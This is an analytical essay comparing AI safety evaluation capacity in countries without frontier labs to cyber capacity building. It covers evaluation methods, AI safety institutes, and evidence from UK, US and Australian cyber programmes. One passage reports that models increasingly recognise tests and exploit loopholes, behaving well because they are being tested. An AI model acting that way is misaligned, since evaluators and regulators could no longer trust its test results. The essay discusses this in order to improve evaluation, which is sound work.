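# Building AI safety evaluation capacity in states without frontier labs

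## What evaluating frontier AI involves, and why cyber capacity building is a useful comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. These models write software, answer questions on medicine and law, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States or China, but people use them almost everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, counts at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent.

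In most countries, citizens, banks and ministries therefore rely on models that their government did not build, cannot inspect and did not test. Officials can read the developer's safety documents and whatever American or British testers choose to publish. But they can find out whether a model gives sound advice in their own language, or would help somebody attack the national payment system, only if someone abroad has tested for it.

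Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed. A government with no testers of its own presumably faces a worse dilemma, since it cannot get evidence any sooner on the questions it cares about.

Money and expertise do not solve the problem. Britain has the AI Security Institute, probably the best-known government testing body in the world. Yet the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model for testing or to halt a release. It also notes that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms beyond the reach of British law.

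### The steps of an evaluation

An AI safety evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do, what harm it could cause or how well its safeguards hold. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), gives official guidance on running automated evaluations, in which software, often a second language model, grades the answers. The Network brings together testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

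Suppose a central bank worries about fraud against customers who pay by phone. "AI fraud" is too vague to test, so the bank's staff first have to specify their fear, which is that a model can write a text message in the national language that a customer would take for a genuine notice from the payment company. The Network calls such a statement the measurement construct. Evaluators should settle on it before they develop or run any tests, because it limits what they may claim from the results.

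The staff then write the tasks, a set of 300 requests that vary the pretext, the region and the type of victim. They could have borrowed a public test set (a benchmark), and the Network expects most new evaluators to look there first. Borrowed sets have known faults, though. A model may have seen the questions during training, which inflates its score, or the leading models may all score so near the top that the test can no longer distinguish between them. For this bank, there is also probably no existing set in the right language.

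A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester words the request, how much computation the model may use before it answers, and which company hosts it. Testers therefore start by adjusting the wording and settings until the model shows the ability they want to measure, a process called elicitation. In doing so, they may tune their prompts to the same questions that will supply the final score, which the Network ranks among the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the end. The bank would keep about 75 of its 300 requests for the final run.

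Free-form text has no answer key, so the staff write a rubric for what makes a message convincing and have a second language model apply it. Native speakers then re-mark a sample by hand. Their scores may well differ from the model's, since a model trained mostly on English may misjudge text in another language.

Suppose the model produces a convincing message for 48 of the 75 requests, or 64 percent. This estimate is quite uncertain because there are so few requests. If they behave like independent draws, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 75), about 5.5 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 53 to 75 percent. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many requests.

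How the bank should respond to the 64 percent result depends on things the test did not measure. A fraudster may write nearly as well unaided, and checking this requires an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. Some of the 27 failures may be refusals that a cleverer prompt would overcome, and checking this requires safeguard testing, which tries to break through the model's defences. An older model that is free to download might do just as well, in which case restricting this one would achieve little. The Network's guidance does not cover uplift studies, safeguard testing or the interpretation of results. That is reasonable for a technical manual, but a regulator needs the interpretation. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion piece from the Canadian government, helps a little. It recommends that evaluators report enough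 for others to understand, trust and responsibly use a result.

A newer difficulty, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A reassuring score may mean only that the model behaved well because it was being tested. The Network advises evaluators to read transcripts and report any sign that the model had identified the test, but warns that the absence of such signs does not prove the model was unaware of it.

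### What an AI safety institute does

Several governments have set up an AI safety institute, meaning a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them, whatever its official name. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that all three had technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. They mainly did evaluation, but also carried out or commissioned research, helped to write standards, and dealt with companies and with their counterparts abroad.

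AI safety institutes differ widely. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank comparison from 2024, put British funding at £100 million until 2030 and American funding at $10 million for a single year. According to Araujo and colleagues, Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use evaluation work from institutes elsewhere. Japan's approach may be more relevant than Britain's or America's to a state with no frontier lab.

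An institute of this kind usually cannot block a release, fine anybody or compel a company to hand over a model. Araujo and colleagues see some advantage in this, because an institute without coercive powers can stay small and expert and avoid much of the procedure and political fighting that such powers bring. They also suggest that government status helped the early institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses a voluntary request may face compulsion later. That threat carries weight when it comes from Washington or London, but probably less when it comes from a country that supplies a fraction of one percent of a company's revenue.

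The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, evaluates models and represents the Union in the Network. In 2024 CFG found no other member body with regulatory powers. It doubted that one office could both enforce rules and evaluate models well, partly because a company may be warier of a tester that can also punish it.

### Cyber capacity building

The oldest of these institutes is three years old, so there is almost no record of one country helping another to build one. There is a record of similar help in cybersecurity, where it is called cyber capacity building. A state, known as the partner state, receives outside help to develop the laws, institutions, skills and tools it needs for cybersecurity. *Advancing Cybersecurity Capacity Building* (Hohmann, Pirang and Benner, 2017) describes the aim in development terms, as enabling people and governments to pursue their goals with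 less risk from the digital systems they use.

Much of cyber capacity building grew out of police work. In 2004 the US State Department created its Cybercrime Program inside the bureau responsible for international narcotics and law enforcement, and ran it closely with the Department of Justice. *Between Ambition and Pragmatism* (Barmpaliou and Pawlak, 2025) dates the cybersecurity programme of the Organization of American States to 2003, and the first projects of the Council of Europe, the body behind the main cybercrime treaty, to the early 2000s.

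The expansion came in the 2010s. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, began its projects in 2010. Britain started paying for such work in 2012, the European Union gave it a budget of its own from 2013, and in 2014 the State Department added a second programme, for cybersecurity in general. South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Japan launched programmes or centres between 2015 and 2018, most of them for their own regions. Development banks were slower. The Inter-American Development Bank approved its first loan purely for cybersecurity, to Uruguay, in 2018, and the World Bank opened a dedicated trust fund in 2021 with money from Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands.

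The early programmes all funded much the same work. Advisers helped ministries write national cybersecurity strategies, and lawyers helped draft cybercrime laws. Engineers helped set up computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which detect and handle attacks and coordinate the response to them, often for a whole country. All the programmes ran training courses, for police officers and judges as well as technicians. These activities are still central, but Barmpaliou and Pawlak record that programmes have since expanded considerably to include protection of critical infrastructure, cross-border exercises, cyber diplomacy, fellowships and regional training centres.

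Donor governments are the main funders of cyber capacity building, most often through their foreign ministries and sometimes through a development agency or a national cybersecurity authority. Development banks provide loans, and foundations and technology companies also contribute, typically for toolkits, courses and scholarships.

Delivery is more varied. Some donors send their own police and cybersecurity staff. Others hire consultancies, defence firms, universities or charities, or pass the money to an international organisation. The Council of Europe's cybercrime office in Bucharest, which depends on such contributions, has supported more than 2,200 activities for over 130 countries since 2014. Barmpaliou and Pawlak observe that most of the non-government organisations in charge of delivery are Western, and that programmes have not consistently helped local organisations take over the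 work.

The recipients are mostly central government bodies, such as regulators, police forces, national CSIRTs, and ministries of digital affairs, justice and the interior. Few projects have systematically engaged parliaments or local authorities. A few countries, including Brazil, India and Morocco, both receive and give help.

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a coordinating body that the Dutch government helped to found in 2015, has a database called the Cybil Portal, which held close to 950 projects by early 2025. Eight years earlier, Hohmann and colleagues had described the number of past and present projects as small. The forum's community supplies most of the updates, so the database will miss work that nobody reported, and a count of projects doesn't measure their size or what they achieved.

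### How far the comparison goes

Barmpaliou and Pawlak write about cybersecurity, and Araujo and colleagues write about AI institutes, but neither compares the two fields. The comparison below is the author's own inference from the facts in these and the other works named, and a reader who accepts those facts may still disagree with it.

In both fields, outsiders try to pass on skills that are scarce even in their own countries. Hohmann and colleagues found that every government involved in cyber capacity building, including donors, was struggling to build up and keep technical experts. In AI, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call technical staff the British institute's most critical asset. They credit it with recruiting well despite paying less than private firms, but it could offer work on unreleased frontier models. A ministry in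 a poorer state has less money for salaries and no such models to offer. If it does train good people, employers with higher salaries and access to frontier models will want to hire them.

Skills in both fields also go out of date. An analyst who learned to handle the attacks of 2020 needs retraining, and so does an evaluator who relies on a benchmark that every new model now passes. A programme that trains people only once is therefore useful for only a short time.

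Foreign policy plays a part in both cyber capacity building and AI evaluation. Hohmann and colleagues describe donors who used cyber assistance to promote a model of internet governance, open markets for their own companies or spread their technical standards. Barmpaliou and Pawlak report that many European donors redirected significant resources to Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and the Western Balkans after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In AI testing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee already sees the export of AI assurance (testing and vouching for AI systems) as a possible source of British growth and influence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that British firms would gain a distinct advantage if Inspect, the British institute's free test software, became the industry standard. These interests don't make the software worse, but a partner state that adopts it should know that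 the donor gains something too.

Donors probably have less self-interest in funding AI evaluation abroad than in funding cybersecurity. An insecure network in one country can be used to attack others, so a donor that pays to secure it also protects itself. Britain made this argument in its 2016 cybersecurity strategy. A country that cannot test AI models does not endanger its neighbours as directly, because a model is equally safe or dangerous whoever has tested it. Donors may still want partners who can find failures in languages and settings that their own testers overlook, or allies in arguments about standards. Those seem like weaker reasons to spend money, though this is a guess about incentives and is not based on donors' budgets.

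The largest difference is where the system being examined is located. A national CSIRT defends networks on its own territory. Private companies own most of these networks, but the legislature can oblige them to report attacks and cooperate. A closed frontier model runs on developer-controlled servers, usually abroad, and the developer or its government decides who may examine it. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the US administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

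In September an allied government was affected too, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure first that American systems were secure, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, during which the British institute lacked access despite having money, staff and three years of good relations with the companies.

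Training was the main form of cyber assistance, but it is not enough for AI evaluation. A newly trained CSIRT can start work at once because the networks and attacks are already there. A newly trained team of AI evaluators also needs permission for deeper access, and without it may be able to test only what any paying customer can reach.

Open-weight models make this problem much smaller. Anyone can download a model's trained parameters and test it on their own computers without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So a state with enough computing power can test, without restriction, models that are only months behind the frontier. It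 still gets no warning about the newest closed models before its citizens start using them.

A new CSIRT also has many peers to learn from. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association of almost 600 teams, runs training, mentoring and fellowships, and there are regional networks in Asia, Europe, the Pacific and the Arab world. Barmpaliou and Pawlak credit this community's habits of trust with sustaining cooperation fairly well through geopolitical tension. The AI Network dates from November 2024 and has ten members, with Kenya the only one in Africa. The membership figures are not quite comparable, since FIRST includes the teams of individual organisations and AI has private and non-profit evaluators outside the Network, but the CSIRT community does have more accumulated practice. The Network's own guidance leaves open which practices an evaluator with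 few resources should prioritise, though most of these states would ask that first.

Incident responders also get better feedback than evaluators, because they can usually tell whether they handled an attack well. An evaluator who warns that a model could help fraudsters may never learn whether the warning was right. The developer may fix the fault, the fraudsters may prefer another tool, or the fraud may happen without anyone tracing it to a model. This is again an inference, but if it is correct, a weak evaluation team could work for years without anyone, including its own members, noticing that it is weak.

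Last, AI changes faster than cybersecurity. Cybersecurity changes quickly too, but several of the things that capacity builders deliver keep their value. For example, donors still help partner states bring their laws into line with the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty. In AI, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Testing became less reliable during the same year, for the reasons given above. A five-year assistance project that specified its tests at the start would spend most of its life applying them to models built after the donor signed. A donor would do better to provide continued funding for people who can write new tests than to pay for any particular set.

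## What evaluations of cyber capacity building found

In development work, an evaluation is a study of whether a programme achieved what its funders wanted, not a test of an AI model. Evaluators of cyber programmes distinguish between outputs, outcomes and impact. An output is what a project delivers directly, such as trained staff, equipment or a draft law. An outcome is a change in behaviour that follows, such as more prosecutions under the new law. Impact is the longer-term effect, such as less cybercrime or a stronger economy. Carolin Weisser Harris of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) and Phil Sheriff of Royal Holloway, University of London, explain these terms in *Evaluating cyber capacity building*, an interview with the Lithuanian security firm NRD Cyber Security.

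The two institutions run a joint project on measuring impact, and its slides, GCSCC's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* (2024), apply the terms to setting up a national CSIRT. The outputs are the number of people trained, their test results and their certificates. The outcomes include better detection of attacks and faster repair of weak systems. To measure the outcomes, an evaluator needs scans of the country's networks, audits of how the team handled incidents, and feedback from the organisations it serves. Impact is even harder to measure, and for one of the intended impacts the slides list only question marks for the indicator and the data source.

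A donor can count outputs on the day a course ends. Everything after that takes time, money and the partner state's permission to look.

### The UK government's reviews of its own programmes

The British government publishes summaries of the annual reviews of its cyber programmes. Each summary rates the programme's outputs with a number and usually its outcomes with a colour. The government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (21/22)* defines green as fully on track to meet or exceed the outcome targets, amber as on track but with some doubts among reviewers, and amber/red as off track and unlikely to meet the targets unless somebody acts. These ratings are forecasts, so a green rating does not mean that the programme has achieved its outcomes.

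The summaries do not define the scores, but a 4 seems to mean that a programme delivered more or less what it had planned. Reviewers of the Indo-Pacific programme treated an outcome score of 4 as equivalent to green. Reviewers of the Africa programme gave every output a 4 and wrote that the programme had achieved "almost all of its outputs".

In 2021–22 the main British programme ran 40 projects worth £14.3 million, an average of about £357,000 each. It scored 3 for outputs and amber for outcomes. Reviewers rated it green on citizens' online habits and on criminal justice, amber on protecting critical infrastructure, and amber/red on persuading companies to build security into their operations.

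The evidence for these ratings varied a lot. More than 18,500 people had gained basic security skills through awareness campaigns, and surveys suggested that their habits had improved significantly. A project with Interpol had supported the arrest of 11 suspected cybercriminals in Nigeria. These are changes outside the programme itself, but the summary gives no comparison group for the surveys, and Interpol might have made the arrests anyway. On infrastructure, one listed result was that seven Southeast Asian states had "gained awareness of the benefits" of a further project, which reflects promotion of that project more than any improvement in protection.

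The reviewers advised the government to run fewer projects, tie each to one outcome, and look more closely at whether the benefits last after the support stops. They also asked for an information system showing each project's aims, what it delivered, what it spent and in which countries. Work on the system had started, but the programme evidently could not yet produce this overview for its 40 projects. The year before, the UK government's *Annual Review (20/21 Ver.)* had marked a group of projects that included technical training for officials in Somaliland as "Not assessed".

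Britain then split the programme into several regional ones and a smaller global one, whose planned budget fell by more than half after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (22/23)*, the global programme also adopted a new evaluation method, outcome harvesting. Evaluators collect changes that have already happened and work backwards to ask whether the programme contributed. This suits small projects whose effects nobody could specify in advance, but evaluators who look for changes will mostly find successes and learn little about the projects that changed nothing.

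The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review (23/24)* reports the following year's results for the Global Cyber Programme, which spent £8.1 million. Staff collected 11 "change stories". Three came from Oman, where a British contractor had helped to write a workforce strategy and get it into university courses. Two concerned the same conference in Ghana, and one of those was about collecting and listing the pledges participants had made. The programme scored 4 for outputs and amber for outcomes. In explaining the amber rating, the reviewers referred to parts of the programme that "remain unmeasured".

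Late that year the programme also spent £1.065 million, about 13 percent of its annual total, on work by Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems and warns the people responsible for them. The reviewers recommended hiring a qualified outsider to check the quality of the work and find out how it was linked to impact, which suggests that the programme's own staff could not assess it. The purchase may still have been a good one. According to one of the change stories, Shadowserver's reports shortened the time that flaws in a type of network equipment stayed open to attack.

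The gap between outputs and outcomes is clearest in Africa. In 2023–24 the Africa programme spent £4.5 million on 11 outputs, including incident response training for the Kenyan government, digital forensics training for Nigerian judges and support for joint police operations. All 11 scored 4, but the UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* rated the programme's outcome amber. The reviewers told the programme to define its outputs and outcomes with clear indicators, and to keep tracking the outcomes until at least March 2026.

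Both the Africa and Global programmes had scored 3 and amber the year before, so delivery improved while confidence in the outcome stayed the same. Outcomes may take longer than a year to appear, in which case the donor should carry on. Or the courses may not change how anybody works, in which case the donor should stop and try something else. To tell which is true, a donor has to know how well the trainees did their jobs before the courses and some time afterwards. The Global programme's reviewers asked for something close to this, an assessment of beneficiaries' capacity at the start and end of each project.

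The Indo-Pacific programme did better. It spent £4.8 million in 2023–24, scored 4 for outputs (three of its seven outputs got a 3) and reached green for outcomes, up from 3 on both measures the year before. The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* for the region gives some reasons. The core team worked from Jakarta, built relationships with national cyber agencies before training them, and could move activity between partners as opportunities came up. These reasons seem plausible.

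However, the evidence for the green rating is limited. The reviewers wrote only that the programme was "beginning to contribute" to its intermediate outcomes. They rated its overall risk as high and asked for better indicators here too. Reviewers also had no fixed standard shared across the regional programmes, so some of the difference between the green rating in Jakarta and the amber rating in Africa could reflect differences between the reviewers rather than the programmes.

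Reviews like these can show whether a donor delivered what it paid for and where its managers have doubts. These reviewers were candid, given that the government was assessing its own spending. But the summaries don't estimate what would have happened without the programme, so they cannot show that it caused an improvement.

### Audits and outside reviews

*Global Cybercrime* (2023) is an independent audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal spending for Congress. It examined how the departments of State, Justice and Homeland Security help other countries fight cybercrime. It found plenty of activity and many individual successes, but also that the State Department, which leads on foreign assistance, had never comprehensively evaluated the combined effort.

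The agencies surveyed trainees after courses, counted arrests and convictions, noted which countries asked to join the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, and recorded requests for more training. Some of these measures are hard to interpret. A police force may ask for a second course because the first was excellent or because it achieved little. The successes the FBI reported included positive verbal feedback from trainees in Kazakhstan and a joint operation with German police against an online drug market, which led to more than 100 arrests and the seizure of over $30 million. Germany could presumably have investigated a drug market without American capacity building.

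The State Department's rules require one evaluation of each major programme every five years, or once in the programme's life. The department planned to meet this requirement for its cybercrime programme by evaluating a single project, a forensics training centre in Estonia. GAO objected that one project could not show whether the whole programme was working. Estonia was also an odd choice because it ranked third of 194 countries in the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index, while most partner states have much weaker infrastructure and may not be able to supply the same data.

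US funding was hard to total, and without a total nobody can work out what an arrest or a new law cost. Members of an expert panel convened by GAO complained that no single source summarised the funding and that they might have to check four. A Justice Department official agreed that there was little transparency and could not see the State Department's total.

The State Department's law enforcement bureau has since completed an evaluation, in June 2025, and GAO now lists its recommendation as implemented. The evaluation covered projects in one programme, on cybercrime and intellectual property, that were active between the 2019 and 2023 fiscal years. According to GAO's summary, the programme made significant progress on three of its four goals, including getting partner countries to adopt cybercrime laws and to join treaties and information-sharing networks. The fourth goal appears to be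 enforcement. Arrests, seizures, prosecutions and convictions had increased in some priority countries, and the evaluators focused on how the programme could improve.

This is probably the most favourable official finding on cyber assistance, because it covers several years and includes what police and courts did afterwards. However, the evaluation was internal, with one of the bureau's own social scientists assigned to work with the programme's staff, and it covered one programme rather than all of the three departments' work. As in Britain, progress was clearest on laws and treaties, which a donor can help to draft and promote, and less consistent on enforcing those laws.

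Australia has spent more than Britain did in any of these years, over a longer period. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) page *Capacity Building* reports 156 initiatives worth A$71.9 million in 24 countries of Southeast Asia and the Pacific between 2016 and 2024. In November 2022 the department advertised for an independent team to review the programme. According to the tender notice, DFAT's *Cyber and Critical Tech Cooperation Program* (2022), the team would assess the programme's relevance, effectiveness and efficiency, and its theory of change, meaning the steps by which activities are supposed to produce results.

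It is unclear whether the department published the review's results. Its page describes a refocused programme meant to be "more targeted, impactful and sustainable", but cites no findings from the review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the 156 initiatives worked, or whether the evidence influenced the change of direction.

The average Australian initiative cost about A$460,000, similar in scale to the British projects of 2021–22. Projects this small are hard to evaluate well because a careful before-and-after study with a comparison group could easily cost a large fraction of the grant. A donor with dozens of them will tend to evaluate them all superficially. This may be the best argument for the British reviewers' advice to run fewer projects.

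### The Oxford maturity model and the 73-country study

Cross-country statistics avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare states with more and less capacity, regardless of who paid for it. They need a common measure of capacity, and the most developed is GCSCC's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM), first published in 2014. It covers five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture and society, knowledge and skills, law and regulation, and standards and technology. It divides these into more than 50 narrower aspects, such as incident response or the training of judges and police. Assessors place a country at one of five stages on each aspect: start-up, formative, established, strategic or dynamic.

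For most assessments, a team of two to four people visits the country for three or four days and holds about ten group sessions, of around two hours each, with officials, police, companies, academics and others. The team checks what it hears against documents and proposes scores. The government then reviews every judgement until both sides agree, which can lengthen the process by up to a year. The government owns and publishes the final report. The review presumably catches mistakes, but it also lets the government argue for higher scores.

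According to GCSCC's *A Decade of Research on Cybersecurity Capacity*, the centre and its partners had completed 138 assessments by April 2024. These covered 94 countries, 44 of them twice.

*Cybersecurity capacity-building* (Creese, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) uses the model to examine whether capacity makes a difference. It covers 73 countries. GCSCC had assessed 42 of them, and the other 31, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, had answered an online questionnaire. The paper averages each country's results into one score between 1 and 5. The mean was 1.67, and 58 of the 73 countries scored below 2, so most had barely begun to build capacity.

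They then estimated an equation of this form for six different outcomes:

outcome = a + b₁ × capacity + b₂ × ln(internet users) + b₃ × (percentage of people online) + b₄ × ln(GDP per person) + error

The coefficient of interest, b₁, is the difference in the outcome between two countries one full stage apart in capacity but alike in wealth, number of internet users and share of people online. The estimates below are from the working paper by Creese and colleagues.

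| Outcome | Countries | Difference for one extra stage of capacity | Standard error | Significant at 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed software, as a percentage of all software installed | 40 | −18.0 points | 6.5 | Yes |
| Computers that encountered malware, percent | 41 | −5.0 points | 4.8 | No |
| Internet and technology use by individuals (scale of 1 to 7) | 58 | +0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
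| The same, by businesses | 58 | +0.60 | 0.28 | Yes |
| The same, by government | 58 | +0.69 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Voice and accountability (political participation and free expression, in standard deviations) | 73 | +0.56 | 0.18 | Yes |

These effects look large partly because a one-stage gap is about two standard deviations of the capacity score (SD = 0.48). A more ordinary gap of one standard deviation is associated with about 9 percentage points less unlicensed software and 0.3 points more individual use.

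Malware is the only one of the six outcomes that directly measures attacks on people's computers, and the only one on which the researchers found no significant effect. The estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 5. Creese and colleagues note that it is in the expected direction and attribute the lack of significance to a shortage of data. That is plausible, although the data on unlicensed software covered one fewer country and still gave a significant result. The malware data also came only from computers running Microsoft's security products, and those computers may not be typical in countries where much of the software is unlicensed.

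Two of the positive results are partly circular. The maturity model counts legal protection of free expression as part of cybersecurity capacity, so it's not very surprising that high-scoring countries also do well on an index of free expression. Creese and colleagues also say that having licensed software is in some respects a sign of capacity, so that row of the table may be comparing capacity with itself.

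Wealth is the obvious alternative explanation for the rest. Rich countries can afford cybersecurity, and they also have more online services and less pirated software. GDP per person alone accounts for 44 percent of the variation in capacity scores. When the researchers also take internet use into account, a country with twice the income per person scores about 0.15 higher. (The working paper's text makes this relationship look a hundred times stronger, because it treats a coefficient on a logarithm as the effect of a 1 percent change.)

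The equation controls for wealth, which rules out the crudest version of the objection. But wealth and capacity have a correlation of 0.84 in the 40 countries with piracy data. Few countries are poor with high capacity or rich with low capacity, so the effects of wealth and capacity are hard to separate. According to the study's diagnostic figures, the overlap between capacity and the control variables roughly doubles the uncertainty in the capacity estimate for piracy. The piracy result is fragile because it rests on about a quarter as many usable contrasts as the number of countries suggests.

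A control for income also does not account for the quality of government, since two countries with the same GDP per person may have very different civil services. The one with competent ministries will probably write a better cybersecurity strategy, run better online services and enforce copyright more strictly, even if the strategy has no effect on online services or copyright enforcement. The equation has no variable for quality of government, which seems at least as serious a problem as wealth.

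Causation may also run the other way. A government that puts its tax system and land registry online has a strong reason to build up cybersecurity, so heavy use of technology could be producing the capacity. The study cannot rule this out because it compares countries at one point in time. In many countries, researchers also measured the supposed effect before the supposed cause, because the figures on technology use ended in 2016 and those on malware in early 2017, while the GCSCC assessments ran from 2015 to 2020. Creese and colleagues got similar results from a path analysis, which estimates a diagram of links among the variables. But researchers choose the direction of each link before they start, so the method cannot confirm that the directions are right.

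Even a perfect version of this study would not show whether foreign assistance increases capacity, which is a donor's main question. It compares levels of capacity and contains no data on assistance. A country might have reached stage three through its own taxes, its banking industry or a large army. The finding that capacity is valuable could be correct even if every donor programme had failed to increase it.

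The 44 repeat assessments may be more useful. Researchers could combine them with records of how much help each country received and test whether scores rose faster in countries that received more. This would remove the influence of anything about a country that stays the same. However, the maturity model gives credit for strategies, laws and response teams, which are what donors deliver, so a higher score might mean only that donors had delivered them.

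### Why there are so few trials

A randomised trial assigns support at random. With enough participants, those who get the support and those who don't are alike on average in wealth, competence and everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the support. This would deal with most of the difficulties above. In a 2025 essay, *A Tale of Two Conferences*, Sheriff reports from his searches of the evidence that people have attempted such trials in cybersecurity "very infrequently".

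There is one good example from a developing country's government. *General Skills Training for Public Employees* (Keefer, Roseth and Santamaria, 2024) tested two ways of teaching Argentine officials about phishing, the use of fake emails to steal information or plant malicious software. The experiment, run with Argentina's Cabinet of Ministers in September and October 2023, randomly divided 1,918 officials into three groups. One group received five emails inviting them to take two online courses of about 20 minutes each. Another received five simulated phishing emails, each followed within two days by a message that told them how they had done and explained the trick. The control group received nothing.

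At the end, everyone received three more fake phishing emails of increasing difficulty. The online courses had no detectable effect on how many people clicked the links, mainly because only 3 percent of the officials in that group, about 19 of 639, finished a course.

Practice with feedback did somewhat better. On the medium-difficulty email, 1.9 percent of that group clicked, against 3.9 percent of the control group. Almost nobody clicked on the easy email, so there was no difference between the groups. On the hard one, the rates were 7.0 and 9.1 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the three emails, they found a reduction in clicks. Neither kind of training made officials more likely to report a suspicious email to the security team, although the researchers claim an improvement in reporting in the paper's abstract. They suspect that reporting was too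 much trouble, because officials had to find the right address and write to it.

The trial lasted two months and concerned one narrow habit, so it provides little evidence on whether a CSIRT or a cybercrime law works. It does show how misleading an output can be. A conventional progress report could have truthfully stated that the project had offered online cybersecurity training to 639 officials in five rounds, on schedule. That might well have earned a 4 under a scoring system like the British one.

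Most cyber capacity building is harder to randomise than email training. A country has one national strategy and one national CSIRT, so the natural unit for a trial is the whole country, which limits the sample size. Suppose a donor persuaded 20 states to let it randomly choose ten to get help first, and their maturity scores varied as much as those in the 73-country study. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be 0.48 × √(2/10), or about 0.21 of a stage. For the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, the effect would have to be about 0.6 of a stage, which is more than a standard deviation. Adjusting for earlier scores would help, but the trial could still fail to detect the effect of a realistic programme that worked. Donors also choose partners partly for political reasons and are unlikely to choose them by lottery.

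A donor has far more units to randomise within a country than across countries, such as officials, hospitals, courts or local governments. It can still train everyone by randomising the order in which they get the training and using those still waiting as the control group. Britain's Evaluation Task Force did this in 2025 for a course that prepares civil servants to teach evaluation methods, as its *Evaluation Academy* (2025) explains. The trial mainly measured participants' confidence and the size of their professional networks, which are weaker measures than a test of what they could do. Still, it shows that a government can run a trial of a training course for specialists, so the subject matter cannot fully explain why cyber programmes have had almost no trials.

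### The dispute over whether anyone can measure impact

Some practitioners believe that nobody can measure the impact of cyber capacity building properly, or that measuring it would cost more than it is worth. Sheriff, who disagrees, reports their argument that the effects are too spread out and depend on too many things outside the programme. They also argue that the available data do not fit the purpose and that methods from medicine and development aid do not suit cybersecurity. Budgets are already tight, they say, and evaluation takes money that could be spent on partner states.

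This is partly right. When security works, the result is often an attack that did no damage, and those are hard to count. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former Estonian official, told a GCSCC conference in 2024 that Estonia escaped the 2017 NotPetya attack, which did enormous damage elsewhere, because it had fixed the relevant flaws in time. Politicians there concluded that the attack had not been a serious problem. She also spoke of a "dearth of hard data" on the impact of capacity building.

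Recorded crime can rise because a programme is working. A country that sets up a good CSIRT will notice attacks that it used to miss, and companies that trust the team will report more of them. The increase may last for several years, and an evaluator who relied on the official number of incidents would recommend closing the programme.

Sheriff accepts that trials may be unrealistic for much of the field and that outside events can mask a programme's effect. But he argues that people working on education, policing and development once had similar excuses and gradually found methods good enough to improve decisions. He partly blames evaluators. At a 2025 UK Evaluation Society conference, he heard talks on health, housing and policing but no mention of cybersecurity.

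Sheriff is more persuasive, at least about outcomes. The sceptics' arguments mostly concern impact, such as national crime figures or economic growth, and they may well be right about that. Their arguments are much weaker for outcomes, such as whether a CSIRT that took nine days to warn hospitals about a flaw now takes two. A donor can check this in the team's own records, as long as someone recorded how long warnings took before the project began.

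The joint project of GCSCC, Royal Holloway and the consultancy Integrity aims to make such measurement routine. Its goals for 2025, set out in GCSCC's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* (2024), included a shared vocabulary for activities and results, a map of all existing evaluations, an online database of outcome measures and agreement on which methods suit which kind of project. The field still needed a shared vocabulary after 20 years of projects, which suggests that its evidence is weak.

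In the same plan, the team warned that it probably could not deliver everything without money or help from others, and that it was still looking for enough to do the minimum. By November 2024 it had produced the CSIRT example described above. The following summer, Sheriff still called the evidence of effectiveness weak. *Benefits of Combatting Cybercrime*, from Oxford's GCSCC, likewise describes a notable gap in the evidence for investing in capacity against cybercrime.

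Weisser Harris and Sheriff argue that donors have to pay for evaluation, the organisations that run projects have to staff it, and partner states have to give access to data. The data may be the hardest to get, because a government may not want a foreign donor to know how often attackers break into its ministries.

### How much confidence the findings deserve

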